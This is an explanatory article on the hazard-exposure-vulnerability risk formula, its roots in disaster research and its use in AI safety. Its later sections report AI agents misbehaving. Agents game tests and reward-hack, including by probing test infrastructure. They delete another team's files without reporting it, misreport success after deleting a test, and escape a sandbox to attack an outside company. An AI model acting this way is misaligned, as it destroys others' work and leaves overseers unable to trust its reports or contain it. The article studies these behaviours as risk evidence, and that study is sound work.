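# Hazard, exposure and vulnerability: the risk analysis behind robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety

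## Four areas of machine learning safety and their risk vocabulary

Machine learning safety is the study of how to prevent harm from computer systems that learn their behaviour from data, such as language models and the software in self-driving cars. Researchers look for altered images that fool image-recognition systems, search finished models for abilities their makers never noticed, and try to express human values in a form that a machine can pursue. One scheme sorts this work into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The scheme's stated justification is a formula from risk analysis, in which the risk of harm depends on a source of danger, how much people come into contact with it, and how badly it damages them when they do.

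*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) sets out the four areas as a research agenda. It revises *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, adding abilities that appear unexpectedly in very large models and dangers in the setting where people deploy a system. The paper defines safety research as machine learning research that makes adoption of the technology more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme ones.

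"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" draws part of its case for starting early from older industries. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development, so later attention to safety has less effect. The paper also argues that market incentives and regulation are unlikely to be enough. Boeing took shortcuts on the design of its 737 MAX airliner to keep pace with competitors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people.

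### What each area covers

Robustness research tries to build systems that withstand hazards. Some hazards are rare and extreme events, including Black Swans, which the people concerned did not foresee. For example, a self-driving car has to recognise a tilted or half-hidden stop sign but disregard one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Other hazards come from adversaries, who craft inputs to make a system fail. An attacker might alter a malicious program until a detector fails to flag it.

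Monitoring research tries to identify hazards, mostly to help the people who operate a system. It includes anomaly detectors, which warn of unusual situations and new kinds of misuse, and methods for making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. Researchers also search models for hidden functions that an attacker planted during training ("backdoors") or that emerged unintentionally.

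Alignment research tries to give systems objectives that represent human values and to have them pursue those objectives safely. Values such as wellbeing are hard to measure, so developers substitute measurable proxies such as clicks or viewing time. A system can then increase the proxy without furthering the value it stands for. In one boat-racing game, a learning agent earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and colliding with other boats.

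Systemic safety research deals with the setting in which a model operates. A reliable model can still cause harm if it runs on insecure software or if the institution in charge of it makes bad decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a comparison with nuclear weapons, which were reliable but which misunderstanding and political turbulence made especially unsafe during the Cold War. They propose using machine learning to defend computers against attack and to give leaders better forecasts in a crisis. Early versions of the paper called this area "external safety".

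The four areas are meant to work together. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even if a system has well-chosen objectives, it could misapply them in a Black Swan event, attackers could compromise the software it runs on, and people would still have to watch for misuse. They compare the areas to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers holes in the next. The areas also overlap. For example, anomaly detection belongs to monitoring, but it can also reveal that a system is gaming its objective, which is an alignment problem.

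*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, uses similar headings. It starts from a classification by DeepMind and lists a lack of monitoring and a lack of systemic safety among eight types of risk.

### Risk, hazard, exposure and vulnerability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), published a year after the agenda, gives the fullest statement of the vocabulary behind the four areas. It is a guide for researchers who want to analyse existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought that discussion of such risks lacked grounding, so they drew on concepts that engineers and safety managers already use for factories, aircraft and power stations.

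Their definitions cover several kinds of risk but not the word "risk" itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A very unlikely accident can therefore still be a large risk if it would kill many people.

A hazard is a source of danger that could cause harm, whether or not it ever does. Safety engineers use nearly the same definition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that an advanced AI system is safe, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguish inherent hazards from systemic ones. Inherent hazards come from the system itself, such as dangerous materials in a chemical plant. Systemic hazards come from the organisation and society around the system, such as careless management or a weak safety culture.

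Exposure is how much people, property or other systems ("elements at risk" in risk analysis) come into contact with a hazard. Vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage once the hazard reaches them. The term also covers the factors that make them more susceptible.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the terms with an industrial plant that might leak chemicals. The owners can reduce the hazard by switching to less dangerous chemicals. They can reduce exposure by building the plant far from populated areas, so that a leak reaches fewer people. They can also reduce the workers' vulnerability by giving them protective clothing, so that a leak that reaches them injures them less.

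The same division applies to a car journey. Driving more slowly reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika add a case from computer security, in which a company fears that an outside supplier will leak its data. The company can work with more trustworthy suppliers (hazard), keep suppliers out of the rooms where it stores sensitive data (exposure), or encrypt the data so that a stolen copy is unreadable (vulnerability).

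A threat is a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, so a supplier who plans to steal the data is a threat, but a chemical leak is only a hazard. The phrase "threat model" doesn't necessarily imply an attacker. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, writers on alignment use it for roughly what the international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls a hazardous event.

A failure mode is a particular way a system might fail. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but books one to the wrong city. An assistant that could not complete the payment would have a different failure mode, and its developers would need a different fix.

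### The wet floor

A footnote in the appendix to the 2021 agenda already contained a small version of this analysis. Hendrycks and colleagues describe risk there as the product of a hazard's prevalence, the amount of exposure to it and its harmful effect. Their example is a wet floor, on which people may slip.

A fan dries the wet floor more quickly, which reduces the hazard. In the analogy, this stands for systemic safety. A warning sign leaves the floor just as wet, but people who heed it walk around the wet patch and so have less exposure, which stands for monitoring. Among people who do step on the wet patch, young adults face a lower risk than the elderly, who are physically more vulnerable. This difference stands for robustness.

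Alignment is not part of the example. It appears only in the next sentence, which restates the scheme in general terms: robustness makes systems less vulnerable to hazards, monitoring reduces exposure to them, alignment makes systems inherently less hazardous, and systemic safety reduces systemic hazards. The wording was slightly different when systemic safety was called "external safety". Alignment then made systems "avoid creating hazards", and external safety reduced the hazards that a system encounters in deployment.

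Unlike the wet floor example, the chemical plant example has a counterpart to alignment. Replacing a dangerous chemical with a milder one changes the source of danger itself, and alignment research aims to do the same in an AI model.

### The formula and the four areas

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned the footnote's description into an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The formula is older than AI safety and has a history in other fields. In this version, "Hazard" stands for both the severity and the prevalence of a hazard, and "Vulnerability" replaces "harmful effect", the term used in 2021. The equation applies to one hazard at a time. To combine several, an analyst weights each by its probability and adds the results to get an expected risk. The authors call the equation notional and say that "×" "merely indicates interaction", so the equation doesn't require multiplying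 measured quantities. They also give an extended form that accounts for the ability to recover after an accident.

They then assign the areas of research to the factors. Robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment reduces the prevalence and severity of inherent hazards, meaning those that come from the model itself. Systemic safety, on their account, reduces systemic risks by lowering all three factors. This role is broader than in the 2021 footnote, where systemic safety reduced only systemic hazards.

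The table sets the assignment beside the research problems that the two papers list under each area.

| Area | Problems in Hendrycks and colleagues | Problems in Hendrycks and Mazeika | Factor it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Black Swans and tail risks; adversarial robustness | Adversarial robustness | Vulnerability |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; representative outputs; hidden model functionality | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; trojans (backdoors) | Exposure |
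| Alignment | Value learning; translating values into action; proxy gaming; value clarification; unintended consequences | Honest AI; power aversion; moral decision-making; value clarification | Hazard (inherent) |
| Systemic safety | Machine learning for cybersecurity; informed decision making | Machine learning for cyberdefence; machine learning for better judgement among leaders; cooperative AI | All three |

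The two papers classify some problems differently. The 2021 paper puts research on making models honest under monitoring, because people can oversee a model more easily if its outputs faithfully represent what it has learned. The 2022 paper puts it under alignment and treats dishonesty as a hazard in the model. In the risk formula, the same research therefore moves from reducing exposure to reducing the hazard.

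Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss anomaly detection in more detail. A detector can reveal hazards, such as previously unseen failure modes, and it reduces the operator's exposure to them. It can also trigger a fail-safe, a feature that lets a system fail without great damage, when a model encounters an unfamiliar situation. Better detectors also affect the organisation, since operators who receive fewer false alarms are less likely to start ignoring alarms.

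The paper notes that much of the research in the four areas would also fit under three other headings: security against adversaries, transparency, and machine ethics, which is the attempt to build systems that behave ethically. It separately sorts the risks by scale, from the single AI system to the organisation that operates it to the institutions and society that decide how people use AI.

Hendrycks and Mazeika defend the borrowed vocabulary on the grounds that its concepts have proved themselves over time in dozens of industries. But in the 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues noted that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to the new problems of software, and they expected that software methods would not carry over to machine learning either. A programmer can read ordinary code and trace an error to a line, whereas a trained model's behaviour depends on a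 mass of learned numbers that nobody can read that way. Its errors are hard to locate, and it may gain abilities that nobody planned. It is an open question whether hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which work well enough for chemical plants and wet floors, also fit such a system.

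## Where the formula of hazard, exposure and vulnerability came from

Natural disaster researchers developed the three-factor formula for earthquakes, floods and storms. Safety engineers, who study accidents in aircraft, weapons and industrial plants, usually describe a risk by its probability and severity. AI safety researchers drew on both fields. When Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard, they cite a guide to emergency-management terms from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on system safety by the engineer Nancy Leveson.

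### Probability and severity

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. An analyst gives each possible mishap a severity category, from negligible to catastrophic, and a probability level, from improbable to frequent, then looks up the risk level in a table. Functional safety standards, which cover the electronic systems that keep machinery from doing harm, combine the same two quantities.

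Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a university textbook, calls this the "classic risk equation". It multiplies the probability of each hazard by its severity and adds up the results. The textbook then gives a longer version, which it calls the "disaster risk equation":

Risk = sum over hazardous events of (probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability)

Probability and severity together make up the "intrinsic hazard level", so the equation has the same three parts as the formula of hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

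The word "severity" means different things in the two equations. In the classic equation, it already accounts for who lives nearby, so a volcano that is likely to erupt over uninhabited land has low severity and poses little risk. In the longer equation, severity describes only how harmful the eruption is in itself, and the uninhabited land counts as zero exposure. An analyst who multiplied the old severity by exposure would count the same people twice.

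Suppose a volcano has a 1% chance of erupting in any year, 10,000 people live within its reach, and an eruption would kill 5% of them. An engineer multiplies the probability by the severity (0.01 × 500 deaths) and expects five deaths a year. A disaster researcher multiplies 0.01 by 10,000 by 0.05 and gets the same five. The longer calculation is more useful because it separates the eruption, which nobody can prevent, from where people live and how strong their roofs are, which a government can influence.

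The boundaries between the factors are loose, however. In the 2021 agenda, drying a wet floor faster counts as reducing the hazard, whereas in the textbook, the time the floor stays slippery is part of exposure.

### How disaster researchers came to split risk

Until the 1970s, disaster research focused on hazards, and many people regarded disasters as random acts of nature. *The Disaster Risk, Global Change, and Sustainability Nexus* (Peduzzi, 2019) traces how this view changed. Gilbert White had opened up research on the social side of disasters, and by the end of the decade a meeting of experts at the United Nations Disaster Relief Organization had produced a new definition of risk.

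The 1979 definition described risk as the expected losses from a particular hazard to a specified "element at risk" over a particular future period. The losses may be lives, buildings or money. In *Global evaluation of human risk and vulnerability to natural hazards*, Dao and Peduzzi (2004) quote this definition and draw three components from it: how often a hazard of a given size occurs, what is exposed to it, and how much of that it would destroy.

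Disaster researchers separated hazard from exposure and vulnerability because hazards alone do not explain where people die. An earthquake in an empty desert is a hazard but not a disaster. In one comparison Peduzzi reports, developed countries had 15% of the world's exposure to natural hazards and 1.8% of the deaths, while developing countries had 11% of the exposure and 53% of the deaths. Hurricane Mitch killed 18,820 people in Central America in 1998. It was an extreme storm, but it also set off floods and landslides on land that people had mismanaged for decades.

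The older view also affected budgets. If disasters are random, a government can do little except send relief afterwards. According to Peduzzi, 96% of disaster funding goes to response and 4% to prevention.

During the 1980s social scientists gave vulnerability a larger role, and in 1994 Piers Blaikie and three co-authors wrote disaster risk as hazard × vulnerability. The Florida International University page *Revisiting the Foundational “Disaster” Risk Equation* describes this formula as the foundation of much disaster research over the following two decades. It then adds exposure as a separate term and writes risk as H + Ex × V. Taken literally, this formula would give the earthquake in the desert a positive risk, because H remains when exposure is zero. But the accompanying text describes risk only as a function of the three factors, so the plus sign, like Hendrycks and Mazeika's multiplication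 sign, does not seem to be meant literally.

The United Nations now uses the multiplied form. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, a UN reference page updated in November 2026, gives risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability and adds that "there is no such thing as a natural disaster". A 2009 UN glossary had already defined the three factors separately, along with "coping capacity", the ability to manage an emergency with available skills and resources. Some versions of the formula divide by a similar quantity. The glossary's general entry for "risk" combined the probability of an event with its negative consequences, much as the engineers do.

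Climate scientists adopted the framework through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where they worked with disaster researchers on a 2012 report on extreme events. Later work associated with the panel added a fourth element, response, meaning the measures people take against a risk.

### The Disaster Risk Index

Dao and Peduzzi fitted a multiplicative model of this kind to recorded deaths while developing the Disaster Risk Index. The United Nations Development Programme published the index in 2004 to compare countries and find out why some lose more people than others. It covers cyclones, droughts, earthquakes and floods, which caused about 94% of the non-epidemic deaths in EM-DAT, an international disaster database. Dao and Peduzzi counted deaths because economic losses were poorly recorded and hard to compare across currencies. They used the years 1980 to 2000, when reporting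 was fairly stable.

Their starting formula was:

Deaths per year = hazard frequency × population in the affected area × vulnerability

Multiplying the first two terms gives what they call physical exposure, the average number of people a type of hazard reaches each year. They estimated it by laying maps of past hazards over a map of the world's population. Vulnerability is the number of deaths divided by physical exposure. Cyclones, for example, killed 251,000 people over the 21 years and reached up to 119 million people a year, or roughly one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed.

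This ratio measures vulnerability without explaining it. To look for explanations, Dao and Peduzzi replaced the single vulnerability term with a set of social and economic variables, each raised to a power:

K = C × (physical exposure)^α × V₁^α₁ × V₂^α₂ × …

K is the number of people killed, C is a constant, and each V is a variable such as income. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ordinary linear regression can estimate the exponents from differences between countries. Dao and Peduzzi tried 38 variables in areas such as health, education, infrastructure and early warning, and kept those with a statistically significant effect.

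The table gives the results. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation between countries that a model accounts for, corrected for the number of variables.

| Hazard | People exposed per year | Deaths, 1980–2000 | Exponent on exposure | Other variables in the model | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclones | up to 119 million | 251,000 | 0.63 | Human Development Index (fewer deaths); share of arable land (more deaths) | 0.85 |
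| Droughts | 130 million | 832,000 | 1.26 | Access to improved water supply (fewer deaths) | 0.78 |
| Earthquakes | 130 million | 159,000 | 1.26 | Urban growth (more deaths) | 0.54 |
| Floods | 196 million | 170,000 | 0.78 | Income per head (fewer deaths); local population density (fewer deaths) | 0.69 |

None of the four fitted exponents on exposure is 1, the value implied by the starting formula, in which deaths rise in proportion to exposure. Doubling exposure raises the modelled deaths by about 55% for cyclones and about 140% for earthquakes. The fitted models still multiply their factors, but they are not the plain product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

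Most of the other variables were related to deaths in the way specialists expected. Poorer countries lost more people, as did countries that depended more on farming, measured roughly by their share of arable land. Urban growth was probably a proxy for the poor building quality that comes with it. The exception was population density, since floods killed more people in sparsely populated areas. Dao and Peduzzi suggest that denser areas may be better organised, but leave this for later research to confirm.

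The models fit better than Dao and Peduzzi had expected, but there are several reasons to discount the fit. The cyclone model rests on 33 countries, and with 38 candidate variables, some could have fitted by chance. They also left Honduras and Nicaragua out of the cyclone model because Hurricane Mitch had made its predictions for them far too low, and Mozambique and Sudan out of the drought model because conflict, more than drought, may have caused the hunger there. The multiplicative form was itself a hypothesis. The good fit shows that this form can describe the data, but the paper does not test it against another.

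Dao and Peduzzi warn against using the models to predict deaths. The data were imprecise, two events in the same country could cause very different losses, and extraordinary events such as Hurricane Mitch are by definition hard to model. The flood maps showed whole river basins as flooded, which exaggerated exposure. Cause and effect were also uncertain, because poverty may raise the number of deaths, but frequent disasters may also keep a country poor. Adding up the deaths from several hazards gives a combined figure, but they note that hazards which strike together may multiply each other's effects.

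Later UN assessments used better hazard models and accounted for the intensity of each event. According to Peduzzi, a 2009 assessment found that vulnerability contributed most to deaths in weaker events and exposure contributed most in stronger ones. A 2011 assessment found that the risk of death from weather-related hazards was falling while the economic risk was rising. People can leave after an early warning, but their buildings remain exposed. The importance of each factor therefore depends on the strength of the hazard and the kind of loss. In 2019, vulnerability was still the hardest of the three to assess.

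### Existential risk and AI assessment

The vocabulary reached existential risk research before the 2021 agenda appeared. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued that the field concentrated too much on hazards, meaning discrete causes of extinction such as a supervolcano or a nuclear war. They proposed studying vulnerability and exposure as well, because slow weaknesses in societies and technologies could leave humanity unable to withstand a hazard it might otherwise survive. Disaster researchers had made a similar argument about earthquakes. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not cite the article, so they may have arrived at the formula another way.

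The terms also entered AI risk assessment from local emergency planning. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 frameworks that governments, companies and other organisations used to assess AI systems. None of the frameworks specified which risk factors it considered, so the researchers inferred them from the questions and recommendations. They took their categories from the emergency management plan of Colac Otway Shire, a municipality in Victoria, Australia. By their count, all 16 frameworks dealt with vulnerability and 15 with hazard and exposure. Only two considered the risks that a countermeasure might create or leave behind.

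The categories changed when they were applied to AI. The UN glossary of 2009 describes vulnerability as the characteristics that make "a community, system or asset" susceptible to damage. Xia and colleagues use almost the same wording, but apply it to an AI system or something related to it. They treat vulnerabilities as weaknesses inside the system and hazards as sources of harm outside it. A resident of the shire harmed by a faulty AI system would count under exposure.

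The formula also reached AI risk analysis through climate research. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) adapt the climate panel's four elements to the European Union's AI Act. Their example is a system that courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend. The hazards include poor training data and the system's opacity. Legal principles such as equality and the right to a defence are exposed to these hazards. Ethnicity, poverty and lack of education can make people vulnerable, and responses include better governance.

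Ferrigno and colleagues then convert the four elements back into the engineers' two, likelihood and severity. Likelihood depends on the hazards and on how well the response works, while severity depends on the hazards' intensity, what is exposed and how vulnerable it is. Here, however, they describe the exposed asset as the AI system and its applications, whereas in their example it was legal principles. As in the mapping study, it is hard to identify the element at risk when the subject is AI.

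### What the disaster setting took for granted

Nobody can make an earthquake milder, so disaster researchers could usually treat the hazard as fixed and work on exposure and vulnerability. Peduzzi points out that people now affect some natural hazards, because climate change makes some storms stronger and deforestation makes landslides more likely. But people create AI systems from the start, so alignment research can try to reduce the hazard itself. The Disaster Risk Index has no counterpart to this work, since it uses the frequency of cyclones as a fixed input.

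The population at risk was also separate from the hazard, so Dao and Peduzzi could map cyclones and people separately and measure where they overlapped. An AI model, however, can be both a danger to its users and the thing an attacker damages.

Finally, the field had long records of losses. PreventionWeb advises analysts to begin with historical events, which computer models can then supplement with many simulated ones. But a 21-year record was short for earthquakes, which recur at long intervals, and the earthquake model had the weakest fit of the four. For AI, a public database had collected over 2,200 reported incidents by January 2023, according to Xia and colleagues. Calculating vulnerability as Dao and Peduzzi did would also require an estimate of how many people the hazard reached. For human extinction, there are no past losses to fit a model to.

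## Hazard, and alignment as making the model less dangerous

Unlike a disaster researcher, an AI developer can change the hazard itself, just as a chemical company can choose what to store in its tanks. In the risk formula, alignment research lowers this hazard. Whether that is right depends partly on what counts as a hazard, because safety engineers and AI researchers use the word differently.

### Three definitions

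Hendrycks and Mazeika call any source of danger a hazard. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event, or a series of them, resulting in death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* defines it more narrowly, as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if it coincides with certain worst-case conditions in the surroundings.

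At a chemical plant, the toxic liquid in a tank is a source of danger, and a corroded valve on the tank is a condition that could lead to a leak. For Leveson, the hazard is toxic gas escaping from the plant's control. Whether anyone then dies depends on the wind and on who lives downwind, which the plant's designers can't control. Leveson would have designers assume the worst about both.

The definitions give different answers for some cases that come up often in AI safety.

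| Case | Source of danger | Condition that could lead to an unplanned harmful event | System state that leads to a loss in worst-case surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model could help design a nerve agent but has no tendency to do so | Hazard | Hazard, if a mistake could bring the ability into play | The hazard is the system giving out a usable design |
| A weak model has a harmful goal | Hazard | Hazard, if someone might later give the model more power | No hazard while the model cannot cause a loss |
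| Snow covers the lane markings in front of a self-driving car | Hazard | Hazard | The snow belongs to the surroundings; the hazard is the car drifting out of its lane |
| A user wants to do harm | Hazard with intent, or threat | Doubtful, since an attack is a planned event | The user belongs to the surroundings; the hazard is the system carrying out the request |

The difference is clearest for a weak model with a harmful goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika list hazardous goals, power-seeking tendencies and dishonesty as things for alignment research to reduce, whatever the model's strength. Under Leveson's definition, a harmful goal is a hazard only if the system can act on it. The weak model's goal could become a hazard if a developer trained a stronger model with the same goal, or connected the weak one to a valve in a chemical plant.

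If a hazard is defined as a "source of danger", researchers can look for hazards in a model before anyone has decided where it will run. However, almost every capable model then counts as a hazard. Leveson's definition gives engineers something specific to prevent, but they can't apply it until somebody has described the whole system. Most alignment researchers study a model on its own, so it makes sense that they prefer the first definition.

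### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Dangerous abilities and harmful goals are both inherent hazards because they come from the model, but they require different measurements. Capability is what a model can do when it or its user tries, while propensity is what the model tends to do in given circumstances. According to Hendrycks's textbook, a risk assessment needs both.

For harm that a model starts by itself, the two combine roughly as follows:

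Chance of harm per task = chance that the model attempts it × chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose one model attempts something harmful in 1 task out of 10,000 and succeeds half the time. A second model attempts it in 1 task out of 100 but succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts. The first causes harm in 5 tasks per 100,000 and the second in 1, so the first is five times as dangerous even though it attempts harm far less often.

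A malicious user supplies the harmful intention, so the danger depends on how often the model complies and whether its help is good enough. Even a model with no harmful propensity of its own can do a lot of damage this way.

In practice, measurements of capability and propensity interfere with each other. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating (for instance, searching the internet for a published solution). Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. The pass rate therefore overstated the models' hacking ability because of their propensity to cheat.

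Kouremetis also added explicit warnings and a list of forbidden behaviours to the instructions, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. A model's propensity to cheat can change with a paragraph of text, unlike a chemical's toxicity, which is about the same in any factory.

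### What a cheating rate measures

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on a task without doing the task properly. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

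OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. A gap that large shows that the models behave differently when they could take a shortcut, but smaller gaps are less informative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may or may not cheat less than Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0%.

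"Hazard" in the risk formula has two parts, prevalence and severity. A cheating rate measures only prevalence, and only for one kind of behaviour. It doesn't measure how much damage the model could do if it cheated on something important. A high rate in a model that can do little may matter less than a low rate in a model that can break into computers. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Cheating on a test became an attack on an outside company because the agents were also capable hackers.

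Small samples also provide little evidence about rare behaviour. If a model does something with probability p on each run, the chance of never seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 run in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 runs without seeing it, and a catastrophic action could matter even if it were much rarer than that.

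People disagree about whether everyday cheating predicts anything worse. Cawley (2026) claims that it does in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. The cheating rate is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but a low rate is weaker evidence of safety, because a developer can train a model to stop cheating in situations that resemble a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder to train on them directly but doesn't show what a model would do elsewhere.

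There is evidence that a model that rarely cheats on its own can cheat often in other circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Nothing inside the models had changed. If their hazard had changed, it depended partly on what they had seen other agents do, which is closer to Leveson's definition of hazard than to a property of a substance.

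Records of ordinary use avoid some of these problems. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. One agent deleted a test it could not convert, then said it had converted the set. These rates cover different behaviour from Gray Swan's, so neither confirms the other, but they show that such conduct also occurs outside evaluations.

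### Removing a danger before guarding against it

Chemical engineers have a rule to reduce a plant's hazards before adding protections such as alarms, relief valves and protective clothing. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The engineer Trevor Kletz argued afterwards that companies should stop adding protections around large stocks of dangerous material and ask whether they needed the material at all. He summed this up in the title of a lecture, "What you don't have, can't leak". The approach became known as inherently safer design. A designer tries to use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, keep it in a less dangerous form (diluted or cold, for example) and simplify the plant.

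The reason for this order is that added protections can fail. In 1984, a leak of methyl isocyanate at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The unit meant to cool the chemical was switched off, and the flare meant to burn off escaping gas was disconnected. The plant used methyl isocyanate only as an intermediate in making a pesticide, and the company could have avoided storing so much of it.

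Hendrycks and Mazeika's first measure against a chemical leak, switching to less dangerous chemicals, follows the same rule. For an AI model, at least three things might count as removing the hazard.

Alignment research is mostly about training a model's aims. If this works, it lowers the model's propensity to cause harm but not its ability to do so. Of the chemical engineers' options, this is most like storing a substance with a stabiliser, which makes the substance less likely to react for as long as the stabiliser works. Similarly, the training helps only while the trained aims last, and someone with a copy of the model can change them by training it further.

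Removing knowledge is closer to replacing the chemical. Developers can leave texts on making pathogens out of the training data, or train a finished model to lose what it learned from them, which is called unlearning. If a model never learned a recipe, no prompt can make it reveal that recipe. But it may still be able to use a recipe that a user supplies or that it finds on the web, and a strong model may work out part of what is missing. Unlearning may also hide knowledge instead of removing it, so that later training can bring it back. Developers also can remove only the abilities they know about.

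The remaining option is to limit all of a model's abilities, much as a plant keeps a smaller stock of hazardous material. This requires a way to measure those abilities.

### Reading hazard from one measure

OpenAI proposed such a cap in late November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable even a well-aligned superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that a perfectly aligned AI far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". On this view, great capability is itself a hazard. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. In the risk formula, however, making people more capable would reduce their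 vulnerability and leave the hazard unchanged.

The proposed yardstick came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him, Pachocki wants to use perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of its training. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss, so with natural logarithms:

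Perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, and lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) on OpenAI's own unpublished code, and OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1). Under the chief scientist's proposal, laboratories would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

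Loss gives developers a single number to follow during research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own losses in reply. In his post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agreed that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. A table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, sets loss beside Anthropic's capability index.

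| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o1 and o3, which are more capable.

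Kaplan also argued that developers could shift the number by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so only the trends are comparable. Finally, a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Refrigerator makers similarly replaced one hazard with another when they switched from toxic and flammable coolants to chlorofluorocarbons, which were safer in a kitchen but damaged the ozone layer.

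Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much capability would still grow under such a cap. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity grew 52% as fast as the capability of the best models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once later training became the only way to improve.

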